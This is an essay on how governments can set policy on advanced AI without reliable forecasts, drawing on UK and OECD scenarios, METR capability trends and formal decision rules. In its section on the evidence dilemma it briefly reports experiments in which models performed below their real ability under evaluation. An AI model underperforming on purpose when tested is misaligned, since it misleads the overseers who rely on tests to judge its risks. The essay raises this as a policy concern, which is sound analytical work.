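# Policy reasoning about technological risks whose course cannot be forecast, with advanced AI as the main case

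## When officials must act without a forecast

Governments often have to decide what to do about a technology before anyone can say how it will develop. They faced this problem with nuclear power, genetic engineering and industrial chemicals whose harm appeared decades after the first sale, and they face it now with advanced artificial intelligence. An official who has a good forecast (a statement of how likely a future event is) can weigh costs against expected benefits. When there is no good forecast, or several forecasts conflict, the official needs other methods, and researchers in decision theory, engineering and policy analysis have developed a fair number of them.

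In November 2026 the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. One gap is that no law requires developers to produce evidence of safety before release. Developers voluntarily let the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, examine their models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a bill that would require independently scrutinised safety assessments before high-risk systems go into use, and a regulator able to delay or prohibit them. The committee also told ministers that it is up to them to decide which risks society should accept.

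A minister weighing that bill would want to know how likely fast progress is. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible versions of 2030, but estimating their likelihood was outside the project's scope. In the mildest, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks; in the most extreme, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The AI Security Institute went a little further in a letter of 29 November to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, saying that its staff "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). According to Inc. Russia (2026), they conceded that they do not know when or by how much progress will speed up, and that much of their data is based on the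 developers' own estimates.

Two days later the Institute published a result that had surprised its own testers. They had spent five months building a simulated company network as their hardest test of hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat the test in just over five hours, the first time the Institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

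The advisers have good reasons for refusing to give odds, but the minister cannot avoid deciding, because leaving testing voluntary is also a policy with its own consequences.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Risk applies when people can work out the chances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. A champagne maker cannot predict which bottles will burst, but knows from experience roughly what share will, and treats the breakage as a cost of business. Uncertainty covers situations too unusual to group with similar cases. Frontier AI is uncertain in this sense, because there is no large set of earlier frontier AIs from which to estimate the chance of failure.

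"Deep uncertainty" is a later and broader term. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave the standard definition in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that connects actions to results, the probabilities to put into the model, or the value to place on the results. Disagreement alone is enough under this definition, so a government whose advisers confidently make conflicting forecasts is deeply uncertain if it has no accepted way to choose between them.

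Warren Walker, Lempert and Jan Kwakkel (2013) turned the idea into a scale. At its lower levels, people foresee a single future with some margin of error, several futures with probabilities attached, or several they can at least rank by likelihood. Deep uncertainty begins where people can list plausible futures but cannot rank them, and it ends where they know only that they do not know. The British scenarios are at the start of that deep range because they describe five futures without ranking them. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes the field's usage as loose and adds that decision makers may also not know what actions will be open to them later.

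Collecting more data can resolve some uncertainty, although the Government Office for Science holds that it can resolve only risk. Before December, for example, nobody knew whether a current model could break the Institute's hardest network, and a few hours of testing settled the question. But no test of today's models can settle how capable the models of 2030 will be.

Bayesian statisticians reject Knight's distinction. They hold that a probability measures a person's confidence, that anyone can have one about anything, and that an official who refuses to state a number still acts as if holding one. This objection has considerable force. A minister who leaves testing voluntary is behaving like someone who thinks dangerous progress is unlikely or testing is not worth much. But a government is many people, so the objection has less force against the second half of the definition. Averaging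 the numbers of advisers who disagree may produce a figure that none of them believes, and it hides the disagreement that the minister most needs to know about.

### What nobody knows about the path of AI

Forecasts of AI exist, but they conflict, and the trends behind them have changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, covers most of what is uncertain.

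Developers can predict fairly well how a model's general performance improves with more computing power, but particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and researchers disagree about how predictable the jumps are. The pace of steady improvement is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, but cannot rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. Compounded over four years, the low rate would let developers reach the same ability with 16 times less computing power, and the high rate with about 1,300 times less. For the upper end, Bengio and colleagues give 10 to 100 times by 2030, well below the compounded figure. A rule that applies only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power would become outdated much sooner at the high rate.

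Timing is even harder to forecast. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software task an AI system can finish at an 80% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. The Government Office for Science reports that the length at a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Doubling every seven months would have raised it to only about 40 minutes by then. The actual rise implies a doubling roughly every three months. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but an official who had planned on the older trend would have greatly underestimated progress within two years.

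Experts also disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that two years would soon bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, while superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. Newer evidence probably supports the higher number. Inc. Russia, citing the Institute's letter, reports that Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of research tasks at their maker Anthropic in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But this share doesn't measure how fast AI is progressing, and the letter lists scarce computing power, a lack of fresh training data and the models' trouble with ambiguous results as possible obstacles.

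Bengio and colleagues, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), note that a given level of capability can have quite different effects depending on how people deploy the systems and how others respond. Programmers took up coding assistants within one to four years of release, but hospitals often need three to five more years to adopt a diagnostic system that already matches doctors in research settings. Rival firms may respond to a safety rule by matching it or by exploiting the delay it causes, and attackers and defenders adapt to each other. This matters a good deal for Britain because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China.

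How much harm AI does by 2030 depends partly on what governments do about it, so anyone forecasting the harm must also forecast policy. The Government Office for Science dealt with this by leaving British government action out of its scenarios, so that departments could use the scenarios to test their policies.

### The evidence dilemma and the dilemma of control

AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting bind for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to damage policymakers could have prevented.

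They trace the difficulty to four kinds of obstacle and hold that two of them create the dilemma. One is limited scientific understanding. Developers cannot reliably make a model behave as intended or explain why it produced a given output, and tests before release poorly predict its behaviour afterwards. In one study, models that researchers had adjusted to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. The other is unequal information. Developers know what went into a model and what went wrong while they built it, and they keep much of this private. They also have stronger systems in-house than the public can use, so outside evaluators may be studying an outdated model.

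Market failures and institutional limits add to the problem, and would persist even if the evidence were good. A company that delays a release for more testing loses customers, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on third parties. Legislatures take years to pass a major law, while leading AI systems improve from month to month. A few models underlie services in health care, finance and other sectors across many countries, so a fault in one model can spread widely, and no single regulator sees all of its effects.

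The basic statement of the dilemma leaves out that governments can remove some obstacles more fully than others. A law can require a company to disclose what it knows, but it cannot make an unreliable test reliable. Compulsory testing is an unusual case because it is an early action that produces some of the evidence officials would otherwise wait for. How much it produces depends on the quality of the tests, and Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models performed below their real ability when under evaluation.

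David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify a change. By the time the effects are plain, industries, habits and other technologies have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

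Collingridge worried about technology becoming entrenched. Bengio and colleagues also worry about policy becoming entrenched, because a poor rule acquires its own agencies, compliance departments and defenders, and may be as hard to remove as a poor technology. If both are right, early action is safest when officials can reverse it, and delay is most dangerous when the technology cannot be reversed. Collingridge similarly advised decision makers who lack knowledge to prefer options that they can correct cheaply once they discover a mistake.

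Collingridge's dilemma describes a tendency, and there are exceptions. Governments removed lead from petrol after half a century of use, though at some cost. Collingridge pictured control being lost over decades, but with AI it may be lost much faster. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and there is no way to recall them, so most of the loss of control happens within hours.

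### Starting from the policy

When governments use expertise, they usually predict and then act. Analysts set out the possible states of the world, attach a probability to each, and value the result of each policy in each state. Officials then choose the policy with the highest expected value, which is the policy *a* that maximizes $\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$, where *p(s)* is the probability of state *s* and *u(a,s)* is the value of policy *a* in that state.

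The method works well when people agree on *p(s)*. When they do not, the decision has to wait until the forecast is settled, and opponents of a policy can stall it by attacking the prediction without discussing the policy itself. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions in such conditions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

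The alternative is to start with a policy already under consideration and work out what conditions would make it fail. Helgeson explains this with a simplified example based on Boston's water supply. A planner working from predictions would commission detailed projections of the region's future climate, with all their errors, and then design reservoirs to suit. A policy-first planner starts with the existing reservoirs and a standard that the system should have at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year. The planner then uses a model of the system to find which combinations of temperature and rainfall would cause it to miss that standard. This divides the possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough", and climate scientists need only judge which category the future climate is likely to fall into.

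The same method can narrow the argument over AI testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compulsory testing costs 1 unit whatever happens and prevents a loss of 20 units if AI progress speeds up as the forecasters imagined. Testing is then worthwhile if the chance of the speed-up exceeds 5%. The specialists' 20% and the superforecasters' 8% both exceed that threshold, so ministers need not decide who is right. If testing prevents a loss of only 10 units, the threshold rises to 10%, and the dispute matters because only the specialists' estimate supports testing. At 4 units the threshold is 25%, and neither estimate supports it. The calculation still requires a figure for the loss, which may be as contested as the probability.

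Officials can also skip the sum and work backwards from a standard, as the Boston planner did. If the standard is that the government should learn of a dangerous capability before a model goes into use, voluntary testing fails when a leading developer refuses access, when companies run their strongest models internally for months before outsiders see them, or when the tests miss the capability. None of these conditions depends on when AI overtakes human experts. The second is already partly true, according to Inc. Russia's account of the Institute's letter. Compulsory testing would also fail if the tests missed the capability, so a minister who worries mainly about bad tests has reason to fund better ones whether or not the bill passes.

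Helgeson acknowledges that this method has drawbacks. A coarse division into success and failure loses information, because a reservoir that narrowly misses its standard counts the same as one that runs dry. The division also fits only the policy it was drawn for, so analysts have to draw a new one for each alternative. Somebody also has to choose the standard, and that value judgement can't be derived from a model. Robust Decision Making, a method developed at RAND, partly addresses these problems by testing many policies against very large numbers of possible futures.

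Officials without an agreed forecast can still work in a rough order. They first describe what could happen, choose a rule for comparing policies across those futures, and decide how much evidence is enough to act on. They then weigh acting now against waiting, test the remaining options for ways they could fail, and write rules that can change as evidence arrives. If the danger crosses borders, they also persuade other countries that they share the risk.

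## Setting out what could happen

Expert bodies have three main ways of describing how a technology's capabilities and effects could change over time. Some write scenarios, which are consistent descriptions of possible futures, usually without probabilities. Some state probabilities for particular events. Others measure something repeatedly and extend the trend. Official work on AI has used all three since 2023, and by late 2026 there is enough of a record to check them against events.

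### Building a set of scenarios

The British scenarios are useful to study because the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published the steps it took to write them. It wrote the first set in some haste in 2023, for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. The resulting document, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025.

The Office began by listing critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI but that nobody can yet predict. Analysts can ignore uncertain factors that are trivial, and important factors that are predictable belong in every scenario. After consulting more than 70 experts, the Office chose five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

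The analysts then turned each uncertainty into an axis with two extreme but plausible ends for 2030. On access, for example, a few companies and countries monopolise the best systems at one end, while at the other many compete and anyone can afford them. Plausibility limits how extreme the ends can be. In the current version from the Government Office for Science, the lowest capability score still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and the highest security score still allows for some malicious use.

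Five axes with two ends each give $2^5 = 32$ combinations, too many to write up. The analysts narrowed them down with general morphological analysis, a technique for finding which values of several variables can go together. They compared each end of each axis with the ends of all the others, 40 pairs in total, and rejected the pairs that were implausible or contradictory. Rejecting just one pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three axes are free to vary. A few such judgements can therefore eliminate most of the combinations. Thirteen combinations survived, the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the Office wrote a full narrative for each.

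The number of scenarios of a given kind does not show how likely that kind is, because the experts voted for variety. AI progress is slow in one of the first five scenarios and in two of the current five, but this does not mean the Office now thinks a slowdown twice as likely. The first set was also deliberately weighted towards trouble, with any largely benign future excluded.

In June 2026 the Office increased the number of uncertainties to six by separating AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it. This matters because a labour minister with a perfect forecast of AI capability still wouldn't know what to expect for jobs. In two of the new scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, about half of businesses have adopted it, people stay involved in most tasks, and many new jobs appear. In Transformation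 Economy, most businesses have adopted it, and only half of the workers it replaces find new jobs.

Six axes allow 64 combinations, but the Office describes only five. It acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume people use AI more as it becomes more capable, though law, cost or restricted access could limit use. The first set included such a case, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 out of 5 for capability and 2 for use. The Office has since merged it into a scenario called Take-Off, which scores 4 for adoption, so a department working only from the current set may never consider very capable systems that few people use.

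### Four speeds of progress

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich democracies, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four scenarios that differ mainly in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. They reviewed the research, interviewed nine experts and extended existing trends, using information up to October 2025. They also found a historical precedent for each scenario. Passenger aircraft speeds, for instance, rose sharply between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply above that speed. This precedent shows that a technology can stall, but four hand-picked cases can't show how often that happens.

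To make the speeds concrete, Hobbs and colleagues used measurements from METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates the length of software task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The starting length was 137 minutes, doubling every seven months.

| Scenario | Assumption | Task length in mid-2030 | The same in hours of human work |
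|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Length levels off at twice its 2025 value | 4 hours | 4 |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days | about 48 |
| Continues | Length doubles every seven months | 24 days | about 576 |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | over a month | over 730 |

The last column matters because each day in this calculation has 24 hours (Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes). Two such days are more than a normal working week, and 24 are over 14 weeks of full-time work.

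The results depend heavily on the assumed change in pace. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as its predecessor, then $n$ doublings take

$$T(n) = 7\,\frac{r^n - 1}{r - 1} \text{ months.}$$

With $r = 1.3$, the "slows" case, fewer than five doublings occur before mid-2030. With $r = 0.9$, where each doubling comes 10% faster than the last, the total time never exceeds 70 months, so task length becomes infinite in about 2031. Nobody believes that literally, and Hobbs and colleagues stop the calculation at a task length of one month, where they think the measure breaks down. They also call the 10% figure fairly arbitrary. If each doubling came 30% faster, their "accelerates" scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3% it would arrive in 2034.

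They had better reasons for thinking that the recent pace could last until 2030, because studies had checked whether supplies of chips, data and electricity could keep growing. Those studies suggest that by then developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4. Such a training run might need 6 gigawatts, compared with the 477 that the United States uses on average, and electricity supply would start to limit growth at about that time.

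The OECD scenarios, the British scenarios and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* agree on a good deal, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they come from overlapping groups of people who read much the same material. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, was one of the nine experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed. Another works at the AI Security Institute, which helped to produce the British scenarios. The British authors also thank Hobbs as one of their outside experts.

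### Whether to give odds

Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities for the four scenarios because, they write, the uncertainty is too great. The experts they interviewed disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions. Hobbs and colleagues consider all four scenarios "plausible" and the evidence too thin to discount any.

Calling a scenario "plausible" could mean it has a 2% chance or a 40% chance, and a minister would treat those very differently. Scenario exercises also end up including judgements of likelihood anyway. When Hobbs and colleagues asked the experts what they expected for 2030, the answers matched "slows" and "continues", which roughly ranks the middle cases as more likely than the extremes. The Government Office for Science declines to estimate likelihoods, yet lists among its findings that AI capabilities will continue to increase. When the Department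 of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios for its own planning, it took high capability as given and dropped both scenarios in which progress slows, in effect giving a slowdown no weight. That may be a sensible choice for a health department, but it is a forecast that nobody can score for accuracy.

Stated probabilities can be scored once the outcome is known. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In a study Bengio and colleagues cite, specialists gave a 20% chance to six years of AI progress arriving in two, and superforecasters gave 8%. If it happens, the specialists score 0.64 and the superforecasters about 0.85. If it doesn't, they score 0.04 and about 0.006. One event is weak evidence about who forecasts better, and reliably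 telling a 20% forecaster from an 8% forecaster would take several dozen comparable questions. Scenarios without probabilities can't be compared this way, however many questions they cover.

Analysts can also combine estimates. Bengio and colleagues report that the forecasters' estimate (presumably the superforecasters', since the specialists were already at 20%) rose to 18% if AI systems were assumed to outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. The chance without such systems can't be less than zero. An overall estimate of 8% therefore implies that the forecasters gave such systems at most a 44% chance of arriving (0.08 divided by 0.18). This arithmetic doesn't hold exactly for group medians, but it gives an official a rough idea of what the forecasters were assuming, and of how far to revise the estimate if such systems appear.

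Critics of stated odds worry about false precision. A figure of 8% looks like a measurement, but it comes from people with no track record on this kind of question, and two careful judges could disagree about whether six years of progress had occurred in two. Critics also expect people to argue about the number and neglect the policy. This does happen, but stating odds can also end such arguments, for example when compulsory testing is worthwhile at both 8% and 20%.

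The objection is much stronger against putting probabilities on whole scenarios. The British scenarios overlap, and the real future may move from one to another, while the OECD's do not cover every possibility. Adding details also makes a scenario less likely, even though readers may find it more convincing. If a scenario has six features, each independently 70% likely, the chance that all six come true is $0.7^6$, or about 12%. It therefore makes more sense to put probabilities on checkable events, such as an AI completing 48-hour software tasks by a given date, than on whole scenarios.

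### What a trend line measures

Most of the trends in these documents go back to METR. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group gives AI systems over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it pays skilled people to attempt the same work. It then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}},$$

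where $t$ is the time a human expert takes, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. This $h$ is the "task length" that the British and OECD authors quote. It measures difficulty, and the AI itself usually works several times faster than a person. Nor does a score of two hours mean that every two-hour task is a coin toss. GPT-5 scored about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

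The Government Office for Science's figures, 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, imply a doubling about every three months. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the same 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and counting from that date makes each doubling nearly five months. The 12 hours are also uncertain, since METR's confidence interval for that model, Claude Opus 4.6, runs from 5 to 66 hours. Using either start date and any value in that interval, the doubling time is between about 2.3 and 5.6 months, shorter than the seven months in the OECD's "continues" scenario.

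The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. In January, METR (2026) had doubled its tasks lasting eight hours or more to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, of which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded collection nearly saturated, and in May the group warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

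METR has since added longer tasks. According to the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on press coverage of the update, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that is right, most or all of the acceleration since 2024 was real.

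METR's tasks may not resemble ordinary jobs. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR compares its human completion times to those of a new hire or contractor who does not know the project. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend suggests. In OpenAI's figures, the length of tasks that the systems complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. Similarly, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

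Which measure an official should follow depends on the harm. Breaking into a computer network is a lot like a METR task, since the goal is clear and the attacker knows at once whether it worked. The fast trend is therefore probably the better guide for hacking, and GPT-6.2 Astra's success against the AI Security Institute's hardest test network is consistent with that trend. Most office jobs involve colleagues, changing aims and arguments about whether the work was good, so someone planning for unemployment should give more weight to Naam and Hong.

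### How the descriptions have held up

An annex to the 2026 British report compares the new scenarios with the old ones and is the closest thing to a review of the first set. In AI Disappoints, the mildest of the original scenarios, AI had improved only somewhat since the early 2020s and investors were looking for the next big development. The Office has replaced it with Slow Burn, explaining that AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity.

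Both scenarios nonetheless score 1 for capability, because the scale is relative to the year in which the Office drew it up. For the same reason, Open Frontier scores 1, while its predecessor, AI "Wild West", scored 3 for a range of moderately capable systems. Open Frontier's systems match those of Slow Burn, but by 2026 such abilities in 2030 would count as a slowdown. The Office had raised its expectations of AI between the two sets, so anyone comparing their scores would wrongly conclude that it had become less impressed with the technology.

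Other changes correct mistakes in the original stories and have little to do with new evidence. The Office raised adoption from 3 to 5 in the scenario where AI displaces large numbers of workers, because AI can't displace that many unless many firms use it. Take-Off scores 1 for safety, whereas its forerunner scored 4 even though it included a system too general for anyone to evaluate fully. The scores are rough in any case. The annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the narrative gives it a 3.

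Apart from AI Disappoints, it is hard to say whether the first set of scenarios was right or wrong, because it gave no likelihoods and the real future was expected to mix elements of all five.

Numerical forecasts are easier to check, but only if the evidence matches the question exactly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index in late 2026. The index uses its own scale, so that score can't be converted into a share of FrontierMath problems solved. Results on FrontierMath's harder tiers wouldn't be enough either, although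 a model that solves most of those problems has very likely passed the undergraduate ones. Scoring the forecast properly requires a result on the same tier and the same version of the problems.

Other forecasts have erred in both directions. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that was too low. Naam argues that *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of imminent superhuman AI, greatly overestimated the research tasks AI can handle in practice. Both assessments can be right, because the first is based on benchmark tasks and the second on everyday work.

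### Is a stall still the lowest case?

Planners use the lowest scenario as a floor, assuming that any policy has to cope with at least that much. The OECD's lowest scenario for mid-2030 was an AI that completes four-hour software tasks half the time. That figure was already out of date when the OECD published it in February 2026. METR had listed the previous leader, GPT-5.2, on 4 February with an estimate of about six hours. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that same month was three times the OECD's figure, with a confidence interval entirely above four hours.

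AI has nearly overtaken the next scenario up as well. In "slows", AI reaches tasks of about 48 hours in mid-2030, but by Faisal's account the best models had reached about 40 hours by November 2026. The OECD's fastest curve would have put them at no more than about 14 hours by then. METR has changed its tasks over time, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. The British Office's slowest trajectory is only five months old, but it also looks low. In it, AI in 2030 completes software and cybersecurity tasks that would take an experienced person days.

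AI's performance on well-defined technical tasks has exceeded the curves, but this doesn't mean that AI will match people at every kind of thinking by 2030, as it does in the OECD's "accelerates" scenario. The OECD's "stalls" narrative, in which AI needs detailed prompting and human review, is closer to what Hong found on real work. It remains a reasonable low case for a policy on office employment, but it is too low for a policy on hacking.

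Progress could also still stall. METR points out that a curve that will later flatten looks just like exponential growth at first, so past data can't show where, or whether, progress will level off. Investors could lose patience, or a conflict could cut off the supply of chips. But progress would then stop at the level of 2026 or later, and existing models would mostly remain in use.

The British set has no scenario in which AI stops improving soon. In both of its slow futures, progress continues until 2028 before it slows. A department that wants to know how its plans would fare if AI stopped improving next year therefore has to write that scenario itself. The scenario should start from what current models can do, with a date and a measured level of capability, so that officials can tell when it is out of date.

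## Choosing a rule for comparing policies

Scenarios and forecasts describe what could happen. To rank policies, officials also have to judge how each policy would turn out in each future and then apply a decision rule, which converts those results into a ranking. Decision theorists start from a grid with a row for each policy, a column for each future and a result in every cell. Helgeson points out that somebody has to fill in the grid before anyone can use a formal rule. Most of the rules are old, and Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) already compared several of them by the axioms they satisfy.

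### Three policies in four futures

This table uses invented scores. Its columns are the OECD's four speeds of AI progress. Each score adds up everything the government cares about, so higher is better. The number in brackets is the policy's regret, which is how far its score falls below the best score in that column.

| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no new rules | 10 (0) | 8 (0) | 5 (0) | −40 (30) |
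| B: testing and disclosure duties | 8 (2) | 7 (1) | 4 (1) | −15 (5) |
| C: strict cap now | −8 (18) | −7 (15) | −4 (9) | −10 (0) |

Under A, the country gets the full benefit of AI in the three calmer futures but is unprepared for the fourth, in which progress accelerates. B does slightly worse than A in each of the calmer futures but prevents much of the loss from acceleration. C gives up the benefits of AI but leads to the smallest loss if progress accelerates.

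The table assumes that the choice of policy does not affect which future occurs. Helgeson notes that formal decision models often need this independence. The assumption is roughly true for a country with few leading developers, but it would be false for the United States, where a strict cap might change the future from "accelerates" to "slows". An American table would therefore need columns for things outside the government's control.

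Before applying any rule, officials can drop a policy if some alternative does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus on this step, which decision theorists call eliminating dominated actions. Here it eliminates nothing, because A is best in three futures, C is best in the fourth, and B beats each of them in at least one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies the same procedure to AI that surpasses humans, and warns that it deals with "known unknowns", which leaves out any future that nobody thought of.

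### From one probability to none

The rules differ mainly in how much they require officials to know about probabilities. Expected value, $\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$, where $u(a,s)$ is the score of policy $a$ in future $s$, requires the most, because officials need a definite probability for every future. If acceleration has probability $p$ and the other three futures are equally likely, the expected value is about $7.7-47.7p$ for A, $6.3-21.3p$ for B and $-6.3-3.7p$ for C. A therefore has the highest expected value when $p$ is below about 5%, B when it is between about 5% and 72%, and C when it is above about 72%.

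Officials who have no idea of the probabilities can treat all $m$ futures as equally likely, a rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

$$L(a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_s u(a,s).$$

The averages are −4.25 for A, 1 for B and −7.25 for C, so B wins again. But acceleration gets a 25% chance here only because it is one of four columns. If the analysts split it into eight slightly different kinds, with the same scores in each, its total chance would rise to 8 in 11 and C would win, even though nothing about AI had changed. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, cites this sensitivity as a good reason to reject equal weighting.

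Often officials know something about the probabilities but can't settle on one number. They can then use a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions that the evidence doesn't rule out, work out each policy's expected value under every member, and judge the policy by the lowest:

$$\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s).$$

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published axioms for this rule, called maximin expected utility, in 1989. If the set contains a single distribution, the rule is the same as expected value. All three policies in the table do worse as acceleration becomes more likely, so only the top of the range matters. With a range of 8% to 20%, the lowest expected values are about −1.9 for A, 2.1 for B and −7.1 for C, so B ranks first.

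That dependence on one end of the range is also the rule's main weakness. If a single adviser persuades the others that 75% is possible, the rule selects C, no matter how many of them think the chance is under 20%. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) compare the set of probabilities to a committee and object that the rule gives the committee's most extreme members too much power.

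Maximin drops probabilities altogether and compares policies by their worst results:

$$\max_a\;\min_s\;u(a,s).$$

The statistician Abraham Wald developed this rule in 1950. The worst scores are −40, −15 and −10, so C wins. Allowing every possible probability in the previous rule would give the same result.

Minimax regret also does without probabilities, but compares each result with what was achievable in the same future. The regret of policy $a$ in future $s$ is

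$$r(a,s)=\max_b u(b,s)-u(a,s),$$

and officials choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 30 for A, 5 for B and 18 for C, so B wins. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* remarks that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases. Under maximin, the loss of 15 from acceleration counts against B in full. Under minimax regret, only 5 of it counts, because no available policy would have avoided the other 10.

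The researchers who work on deep uncertainty often recommend robust satisficing, which means looking for a policy that does acceptably well across as wide a range of futures as possible. With a passing score of $t$, one way to write it is

$$\max_a\;\mu\big(\{s: u(a,s)\ge t\}\big),$$

where $\mu$ measures the size of the set of futures in which the policy passes. With a short list of futures, $\mu$ can simply count them, and with thousands of computer-generated futures it can give their share. Analysts at RAND usually define a pass by regret, so that a policy passes if $r(a,s)$ is small enough. If the limit is 5, B passes in all four futures, A in three and C in one.

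### Agreeing on the policy without agreeing on the odds

As in the earlier calculation on compulsory testing, people can disagree about the odds and still agree on the policy. The specialists' 20% and the superforecasters' 8% were estimates for a somewhat different event, but if they roughly hold for acceleration in the table, both groups would choose B. So would someone who put the chance at 50%, or a minister who refused to give a number and minimised regret. To argue against B on the odds alone, an adviser would have to show that the chance of acceleration is below about 5% or above about 72%.

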